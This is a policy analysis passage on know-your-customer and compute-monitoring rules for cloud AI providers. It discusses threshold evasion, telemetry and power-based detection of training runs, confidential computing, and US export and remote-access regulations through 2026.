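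### Getting under the threshold

Developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of these models each year. Egan and Heim expected this, so they want the threshold reviewed regularly. Interconnected argues that the amount of compute is the wrong trigger if the aim is to stop foreign threats, since a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group running even a tiny workload. Egan and Heim partly allow for this by suggesting light checks on all customers who rent computing power and thorough checks on those above the threshold.

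Their comment also suggests that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on the amount of compute that providers sell to each region. A sudden rise in small jobs from one country might show that developers there were evading the rules, but the figures would not identify a blacklisted company renting through a shell company.

Compute used after training is another difficulty, because some models give better answers when they use more compute at inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes counting all the compute used to develop and run a model, and having providers report very large inference jobs unless the customer is trusted or has permission. *Beyond Training* (2026) agrees that the same identity checks and record keeping could in principle apply to inference. It is less clear whether dangerous jobs would stand out. *Comprehensive AI governance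 requires addressing non-model gains* gives the example of searching code for vulnerabilities, which may not take enough compute to look unusual to a provider.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken the argument further. *Beyond Training* reports the view that these models make control through compute partly obsolete because people can run them in many places. A provider that stops one customer from training a model cannot stop another from downloading a similar one. The KYC scheme works best on whoever first trains a new frontier model, and offers much less protection once comparable models are freely available.

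A customer can also split a training run between providers to stay below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues think this would be very difficult, because each new generation of frontier models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is set just above what today's models used, a developer that needs ten times the threshold must use more than ten providers. But this protection weakens as training becomes more efficient, and a developer that needs only twice the threshold can stay below it with three providers.

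Splitting a training run between distant data centres slows it down, but a developer could train a model partly at one provider and then move it to another. To catch this, Heim and colleagues want providers to measure how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it uses in total. The providers would also have to compare customers, which antitrust law may restrict because the providers are competitors. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, might solve this problem by letting companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

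None of this covers a customer that buys its own chips. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to include large companies' own data centres, but thought this would probably need new legal authority. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed customers' own computers and the lack of combined data from different providers as the main gaps in monitoring through cloud records. It also noted that a customer refused by one provider could split its work among others, including providers in other countries.

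### Other countries and American law

Heim and Egan want AI developers to keep using American clouds partly because this gives the United States a useful point of control, but other governments may see that control as a reason to leave those clouds. Allison and Triolo compare the likely reaction to France's reaction to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that helps American courts obtain data held on servers abroad. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspect that the French AI company Mistral influenced some of this opposition, but they expect other allies to share the concern.

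They suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American providers would only confirm that a developer had filed its report. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for allied countries, in which the provider reports to the customer's home government. Either arrangement would reduce the information that routinely goes to the US government, but the provider would still be American-owned, so American authorities could use legal powers to demand its records. Confidential computing might prevent them from obtaining the customer's data, but the provider would still know the customer's name and the size of its bill.

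A scheme that only one country adopts could also drive customers to places with weaker rules. Both papers recommend an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to coordinate rules on money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes mandatory checks worldwide, inspections of providers' logs and denying unverified users access to large amounts of compute.

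Governments have less reason to cooperate on regulating AI through cloud providers than on fighting money laundering, since some may hope to attract AI companies by staying out. Heim and colleagues consider restricting exports of advanced chips to countries that refuse to join. They acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making them. Export restrictions would also do little to reassure a country that already distrusts American control of its cloud.

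### Providers that build AI themselves

The argument depends on the provider being independent of the developer it checks, but often it is not. Google trains models in its own data centres. According to its own 2023 paper, Microsoft built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips exclusively for OpenAI. Amazon has close financial ties with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain when AI advances quickly.

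They suggest protecting whistleblowers, carrying out spot checks, licensing providers and setting rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Where the developer and provider are the same company, government inspectors may have to visit the data centre. These remedies are sensible, but they hand much of the checking back to the government. The argument for using providers was that they could do this work more easily, and that argument is weakest for the companies that build the most powerful models.

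A provider that sells its own models might also be tempted to misuse its position against rivals. It could use the required forms to learn when a competitor planned a large training run, or it could delay that competitor's checks. Heim and colleagues point to restrictions in other industries on how a platform's owner may compete on it, and suggest similar restrictions for the cloud.

Microsoft's support for KYC also invites suspicion. Interconnected favours the policy but calls it a classic example of "regulatory capture", in which regulation strengthens the established companies. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition in one place but warn of more power for the hyperscalers elsewhere. Both could be right at different times, because a high threshold affects only providers that can host a frontier training run, but lowering the threshold to keep up with more efficient training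 would bring in smaller providers. A government that already depends on two or three providers for its own computing would then also depend on them to enforce its AI rules.

### When the customer is the government

Heim and colleagues mention government agencies among the providers' customers but focus on large companies. Most public-sector AI would fall outside their scheme anyway. The benefits agency's fraud model was far below the threshold, and its main danger was unfair treatment of some claimants, which has little to do with how much compute it used.

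A defence ministry that trains a frontier model would cross the threshold, but the checks make little sense for it because it has no owner with a 25% stake and is unlikely to be on its own government's sanctions list. In the United States, the provider would send any report to the Commerce Department, which is part of the same executive branch as the Pentagon. Egan and Heim want the Commerce unit to work closely with the Pentagon so that the scheme meets national security needs. But the Pentagon also buys cloud services through the JWCC contract, so it would help design rules for its own suppliers and possibly for itself.

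The analogy with banking fails when the customer is a government ministry. A bank usually informs the Treasury about a person the Treasury does not control, whereas a cloud provider that reports a ministry informs one part of the government about what another part is doing and may already have approved. The provider also has little incentive to confront the ministry, because it wants the next contract and may need export licences from the same government. Cutting off a ministry could also stop public services unrelated to the AI model.

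Reporting raises a different problem when the customer is a foreign government. If a British department trained a large model on AWS and AWS reported it to Washington, the United States would learn about another state's work. Heim and colleagues recognise that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies. Under their alternative for allies, the provider would report to the customer's home government. In the British example, the customer is part of that government, so the report would be a check on the department only if it went to somebody independent of the department.

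Microsoft states that no government is above the law. It suggests that US agencies could be required to follow a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology when they develop AI, possibly with mandatory controls later. But someone outside the agency would still need to check that the agency had complied.

A cloud provider's records could help with oversight of a government agency's AI workloads, since Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find billing data very difficult or impossible to alter. A legislature could give a court or a national auditor the right to demand these records without asking the provider to judge its own customer. This approach uses the provider's record-keeping role, which was already highly feasible in 2024, and avoids relying on a company to cut off a ministry's service. The auditor would still need the agency's own files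 to learn what a job was for, and the agency might be able to withhold them if the work was classified.

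## Experiments on what a provider can learn without reading customer data

An auditor who obtains a customer's billing records can estimate how much computing the customer used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. If the chips ran at that speed the whole time, the total would be:

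20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the company's chips average 40 per cent of peak speed, its total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 65 per cent, the total reaches 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. The bill is the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the company crossed the threshold.

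Since 65 per cent is nearly twice Heim and colleagues' figure of 34 per cent, the auditor could reasonably guess that the company stayed below the threshold, but a regulator would need stronger evidence to impose a fine. Billing records are more useful for clearing customers, because a company with fewer than 13,000 of these chips could not have reached 10^26 operations in 90 days even at full speed.

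This calculation depends on the number format, which the bill does not record. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. If 8-bit numbers also double the H100's speed, the company would do about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of peak, and the number of chips that clears a customer would fall to 6,500.

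A provider can improve the estimate with measurements from the hardware. Performance counters on the chips track such things as the number of instructions executed, and the provider can also measure how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory. Traffic between servers helps show which ones worked on the same job. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide. Even an exact count of computation would include the customer's experiments and other work.

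The developer can also calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of the six produce the model's output, and the other four are used to calculate how to change the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

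The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute by either method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss comparing the two estimates as a check. They also think a cloud provider might be able to verify a developer's compute usage without access to proprietary information.

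If the company with 20,000 chips declared the model described above, its declared total would match the provider's estimate, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak. By comparing the two figures, the provider could catch a developer that understated its total by a factor of ten, but it could not rule out a second, undeclared model, because the chips could have done up to 1.54 × 10^26 operations.

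### Telling training from inference

Telemetry can often show whether the chips were training a model or running one (inference), which is also missing from the bill. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a successor to the H100. Of these jobs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

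They recorded nine signals from each chip about once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing in and out. Nvidia chips routinely report these figures, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the customer's work.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages, variability and repeating patterns. They used these statistics to build a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The version they propose for real use first classifies a job as AI or not, and then as training or not. The second step uses only how the signals change over time, not absolute levels of power and memory, which vary between chips and models.

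Training looks different from running a model partly because it takes more computation for the same amount of text. After calculating an answer, a chip that is training a model also has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as calculating the answer. But heavy use of a chip does not prove that it is training. When Rahman and Tajdari compared the amount of calculation with the amount of memory traffic on an H100, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training fell within the range typical of training, so they needed to look at patterns over time.

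On runs held back from the classifier's training data, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the windows from training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds. In a separate test on undisguised jobs, Rahman and Tajdari tested each of nine chip models with a classifier built on data from the other eight. The classifier made no mistakes on eight of the nine, which suggests that a provider would not need to rebuild it whenever it bought new chips.

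In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited an earlier classifier that had reached 95 per cent accuracy, but they doubted that such results would hold in a working data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations. Rahman and Tajdari used nine chip models, which partly addresses the concern about hardware. But they also chose their own jobs, and they acknowledge that real data centres run a much wider variety, including models that serve many users at once.

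The experiment also used no more than eight chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much. Their eight-chip results support this, but it still needs testing across many servers. They tested only Nvidia hardware, so the results may not apply to the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds.

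### One flag in four

In the experiment, 97.4 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct. That figure depends on the mix of jobs, and well over half of the jobs were training. Training would probably make up a far smaller share of a cloud provider's jobs, so a larger proportion of the flags would be false.

Suppose a provider checks each of 10,000 workloads once, and 100 of them are training. At the experiment's error rates, it would catch about 99 of the 100. It would also wrongly flag 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 303. About one in four of its 402 flags would therefore be correct. The table shows the results for other proportions of training workloads.

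| Training workloads among 10,000 | Training caught | Other work flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Checking more often would not necessarily help. A provider that checked every 30-second window, or 2,880 a day, would falsely flag a job that involves no training about 88 times a day on average. If the errors were scattered at random, the provider could ignore isolated flags and act only on long runs of them. But if most errors came from a few jobs that resemble training, those jobs would be flagged all day, and the provider would have to ask the customers what they were doing.

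The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, and the provider can also adjust the cut-off above which a window counts as training. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud provider to prefer a high cut-off because it does not want to accuse paying customers. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low one. A law that required providers to detect training without specifying an error rate would let them choose the cut-off that suits their business.

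Checking only the largest customers would probably reduce false alarms more than either of these changes. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model and ignore customers without one. It would ask the remaining customers to declare what they were doing, compare their declarations with the classifier's results and investigate any mismatches. If 40 customers had enough chips and half of them were training, the provider could expect less than one false flag in a round of checks. But Heim and colleagues think even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

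This filter would exclude the benefits agency's 64-chip job. If the provider lowered the limit to include jobs of that size, it would again have a large pool of customers, with perhaps three false flags for every correct one.

Deliberate disguise can lower detection rates in tests like these, although it can also make training much slower or more expensive.

### The rhythm in a building's power draw

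All nine signals reach the provider through software, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings on the way. That is a reasonable assumption when the provider controls the software, but on a bare-metal server the customer does. A provider that trains its own models, as Google does, would control the readings it passed to an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari think that monitoring such a provider would require tamper-resistant chips that sign their own readings. An inspector could instead install an electricity meter that the provider cannot alter.

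*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates whether one power meter for a whole building would be enough to detect AI training. Large training runs repeat a cycle. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data and calculate how the model's parameters should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange and combine their results, which takes less. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, so power use rises and falls across the whole cluster at once.

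In the published measurements behind their model, this cycle takes about one second, and power use falls by around 30 per cent during the exchange. Inference has no such shared cycle, because users send requests at different times and the software keeps adding requests to the batch and removing finished ones. Its changes in power use are therefore spread over many frequencies.

In a real training run, the rhythm also drifts as chips overheat or the network becomes congested. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency therefore tends to lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. A computer then looked for the path through the frames with the highest score:

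score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores high because its dominant frequency stays strong and changes slowly. Inference may produce a strong frequency in one frame, but the next strong frequency is likely to be different, and the penalty for jumping between them keeps the score low.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, this method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window. The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading covered a full second, detection fell to 32 per cent, because the high and low parts of the cycle largely cancelled out. For the same reason, a billing meter that records consumption every half hour could not detect training this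 way.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window, a building with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's windows into one decision, only 3 of 2,000 buildings without a large training run set off an alarm.

These buildings were simulated. Companies that run data centres treat measurements of a whole site as proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues generated the power readings from a mathematical model. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but they devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real readings. The 96 per cent figure is therefore a prediction about real data centres, and the false-alarm rate is the less certain part of that prediction because it depends on the model of inference.

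Other kinds of work can also produce the regular schedule that the meter detects. Kimpson and colleagues mention groups of servers that only process incoming prompts, and large batches of inference whose results aren't needed immediately. If the benefits agency ran all its open cases through a model every night on a very large cluster, the power draw might look like training. Some of the chips' own power-management cycles also occur at similar frequencies.

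In a public cloud, a building's meter also does not show which customer is responsible for a signal. In the simulations, one job accounted for nine-tenths of the AI workload's peak power, and training jobs that used about 1 per cent each counted as background. An agency using 64 chips in a building with tens of thousands would be indistinguishable from that background. The method is better suited to a site that one company uses for one purpose, such as a laboratory's training cluster.

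### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

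The easiest part of training to recognise was the brief step when the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step more than calculation does, so the current drops and its pattern changes. A slower probe would also work, because accuracy hardly fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

The probe avoids the problem of falsified telemetry, but someone has to enter the data centre and attach it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Their results come from one chip, and other chips may behave differently.

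*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of probe to check whether an operator was doing only the work it declared. An inspector first records the current while the chip does the declared work. Any later reading that differs too much from the recordings triggers an alarm, so the inspector does not need examples of forbidden work. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

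A regulator could use this method where an agency has permission to run a model but not to train one on the public's records. False alarms would make it hard to apply on a large scale. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 a day. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so it is unreliable, but even a rate a hundred times lower would give inspectors more than 500 a day.

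The method also depends on complete and uncorrupted recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that mistake, but corrupted recordings are more dangerous because the monitor can then miss training without raising false alarms. The inspector can test the monitor by running a known training job, but this exposes only some of the faults.

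### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing makes monitoring harder in some ways. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on the generation of chips after the H100. The processor encrypts the customer's virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor and the provider's operating system never have. The system also encrypts the links between the processor and the accelerators. Prompts, answers and the model's parameters therefore stay protected while the customer is using them.

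The customer can check this through attestation. The hardware measures the software that loads at start-up and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Before sending any data, the customer compares the measurement with the one it expected. This check is important because, according to Nvidia, commands from the provider's host computer turn the H100's confidential mode on and off.

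Encryption alone does not stop the provider of a hosted model from reading prompts. If the provider wrote the software inside the protected environment, that software could store every prompt it received. Attestation would let an agency check which version was running, but someone it trusts would also have to examine what that version does.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between chips, while the next generation encrypts both. In September 2025, only Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s for production use. Google offered them only on machines with a single H100, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The benefits agency could have run a modest model on such a machine, but not its training job, which used 64 chips.

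The provider still has its billing data in this mode and can measure how much data enters and leaves. The chip still draws current when its data is encrypted, so an outside meter should also work in principle.

The provider does lose the performance counters. Nvidia disables all of them on the H100 in confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to work out what the chip was processing. Without them, the provider has no direct count of operations and has to assume a utilisation rate. For the company with 20,000 chips, the estimate could again be either 6 × 10^25 or 10^26, depending on the rate assumed. The nine signals in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment are different from performance counters, but the experiment included no reported tests in confidential mode, so its accuracy figures may not apply there.

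### Proving a claim about a workload

Confidential computing might also give an auditor better evidence than telemetry can. Suppose the auditor wants to know which records the benefits agency used to train its fraud model. The agency and the auditor first agree on a program that trains the model and calculates a fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The agency runs the program in the protected environment, and the hardware signs a measurement of the program together with the fingerprint. The auditor then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the dataset the agency was approved to use, without seeing any claimant's file.

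Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use the same approach to show that they ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than on auditing finished models.

The proof also depends on the security of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that protected environments could block any software that both sides had not approved, but that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A national auditor checking a benefits agency may be able to accept that risk, but two governments checking each other's military AI probably could not.

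Proof about one job does not show that the customer ran no others. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors would verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the jobs, and then calculate whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run.

For example, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the company could prove what its chips did for 35 million of those hours, 8.2 million would be unexplained. Even at full speed, the chips could do only about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time with 16-bit numbers, or about twice as many operations with 8-bit ones. Both figures are below 10^26, so the inspectors would not need to know the utilisation rate. They would still have to check that the company had no other chips elsewhere.

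### Purpose and lawfulness

None of these experiments tested whether a provider could identify a workload's purpose. A hospital might adapt a language model to summarise patients' notes, while a police force adapts the same model to search private messages. If both rented 64 chips for ten days, their bills would be the same and their telemetry might be almost indistinguishable. Even a perfect classifier would identify both workloads only as training.

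Inference raises the same problem and may be the more important case for government, since an agency can do a great deal of harm with a model that somebody else trained. A translation model draws power in much the same way whether an asylum office uses it on interviews or an intelligence agency uses it on intercepted calls.

Whether either use is lawful depends on facts outside the data centre, such as a warrant, a statute or the terms on which people handed over their data. A provider can check a specific allegation against its business records, as Microsoft did with one military customer, but the records are much less useful without one. In the fraud-model example, the fingerprint could prove exactly which records the agency used, but not that officials had the right to use them.

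## Know-your-customer and remote-access rules in law

Whether a cloud provider makes any of these checks depends largely on the law. The United States has written most of the relevant rules, although it never completed some and withdrew others. The main rule in force took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires data centres around the world to find out whether their large customers belong to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

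### When renting was not exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of sensitive goods, software and technology need a licence. It advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreigners could also use commercial software on an American server without a licence, as long as they could not download it or obtain its code.

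This position became more important in October 2022, when the bureau began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them. A year later the bureau began requiring a licence to send the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Sending chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia then required a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without one and rent them to the Chinese company.

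### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could catch up. It did not mention AI models. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule within 180 days that would make American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would record names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which customers logged in. The department could also impose "special measures" forbidding or restricting accounts for particular foreigners or for a whole country.

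President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 extended this approach to AI. It directed the department to require providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, and at full speed it would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The order did not specify a number format, and half as many chips would have been enough with 8-bit numbers.

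Another part of the order, covering Americans, required companies to tell the government about their own training runs above 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired a cluster of the size above had to report its location and total computing power. Under this part, a cloud provider would have had to report its hardware but not its American customers. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

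### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department published the proposed rule on foreign customers on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after the deadline in Trump's order. Its main parts were customer identification, reports on training runs and special measures.

Each American IaaS provider would have needed a written programme to identify its foreign customers and their beneficial owners. It would have had to certify the programme to the department every year and keep customer records for two years after an account closed. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers run such programmes and stop dealing with any that did not.

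The department's checks would have applied to foreign accounts of any size, including free trials. They would have covered a foreign student renting one small server, whereas the academic KYC proposal would have reserved its thorough checks for customers near a very high threshold. Providers would also have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign. A provider could have won an exemption from the identification duties by persuading the department that it had a good programme for deterring abuse.

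The second part would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of learning about it. The report would have identified the customer and described the run, including the details that Allison and Triolo thought providers would struggle to obtain. The department deferred the technical definition of a reportable model, so providers could not tell from the proposal exactly which runs they would have to report.

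The third part would have let the department order providers to close accounts or attach conditions to them. This enforcement power was meant to stop malicious cyber activity, so it probably would not have covered a foreign government that used AI to discriminate against its own citizens.

The department appears never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, from the news agency IANS (2026). The bill suggests that providers still have no general duty to report, since there would be little need for it if such reports were already compulsory.

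### California's computing clusters

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made providers check American customers too. Most of it dealt with developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100m to train. A separate part covered anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to:

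- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses used to reach the cluster, with the time of each access
- hold the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

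The shutdown duty would have been fairly easy to meet technically. Heim and colleagues had already judged that providers could easily cut off a whole account, and the bill did not require providers to find one model among a customer's other work. Assessing the customer's intentions would have been harder, because the provider would mostly have relied on what the customer said.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, places its safety duties on developers and does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

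### The Diffusion Rule and what survived it

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models and created special authorisations for trusted data centres, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

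The rule set quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip power equal to trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Most countries outside a group of close allies would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. American hyperscalers could have qualified for an authorisation to build outside these quotas. In return, they would have had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. For many governments, an American provider would have been the easiest source of advanced chips.

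The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that supplying computing power to train a model for a Chinese company could need a licence if the supplier knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not apply to most commercial rentals of computing power.

For the next year and a half, companies could not be sure which older requirements still applied. Among those in doubt was the test based on a company's headquarters, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to another part of the regulations. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that this test still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Data centres that might have received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice.

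Meanwhile, the government made some direct chip sales to China easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Buyers had to check their own customers so that people on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries could not use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). This form of KYC applied only to buyers of those chips, not to every cloud provider.

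### The rule in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also controls remote access by restricting the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). The bureau will decide applications case by case.

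CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer's company has its headquarters, although the article says the restriction applies to data centres in those countries.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller in Singapore if it knows the reseller's customer is Chinese.

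Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and plans to rent 500 of them to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company. If the seller knows about the plan, it needs a licence. The rule's wording appears to cover all 4,000 chips, because the test concerns the data centre receiving them and not just the 500 chips the subsidiary will use. If the subsidiary starts renting a year after delivery, the data centre's owner or operator has to apply for the licence instead.

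Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". That threat is vague, but a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon struggle to compete.

The rule's second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, because the bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

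### Counting to 12 million

The threshold for a significant amount of computing power is 12,000,000 TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a B200 about 2,250 trillion:

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

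Both chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length halves, so their TPP stays the same. The number format, which made the total in Biden's order ambiguous, therefore hardly matters here. The provider also does not need to estimate utilisation or examine what the chips are doing, because it can simply add up the TPP of the chips a customer has rented.

The threshold is also far lower. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023, the chips would cost about $2.7m a month, which a medium-sized technology company could afford. The benefits agency's 64 chips come to about a million TPP, or a twelfth of the threshold.

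TPP measures capacity, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a week has access to as much TPP as one that rents them for a year. The TPP available to a customer of a hosted model is harder to count because its requests may share chips with those of other customers.

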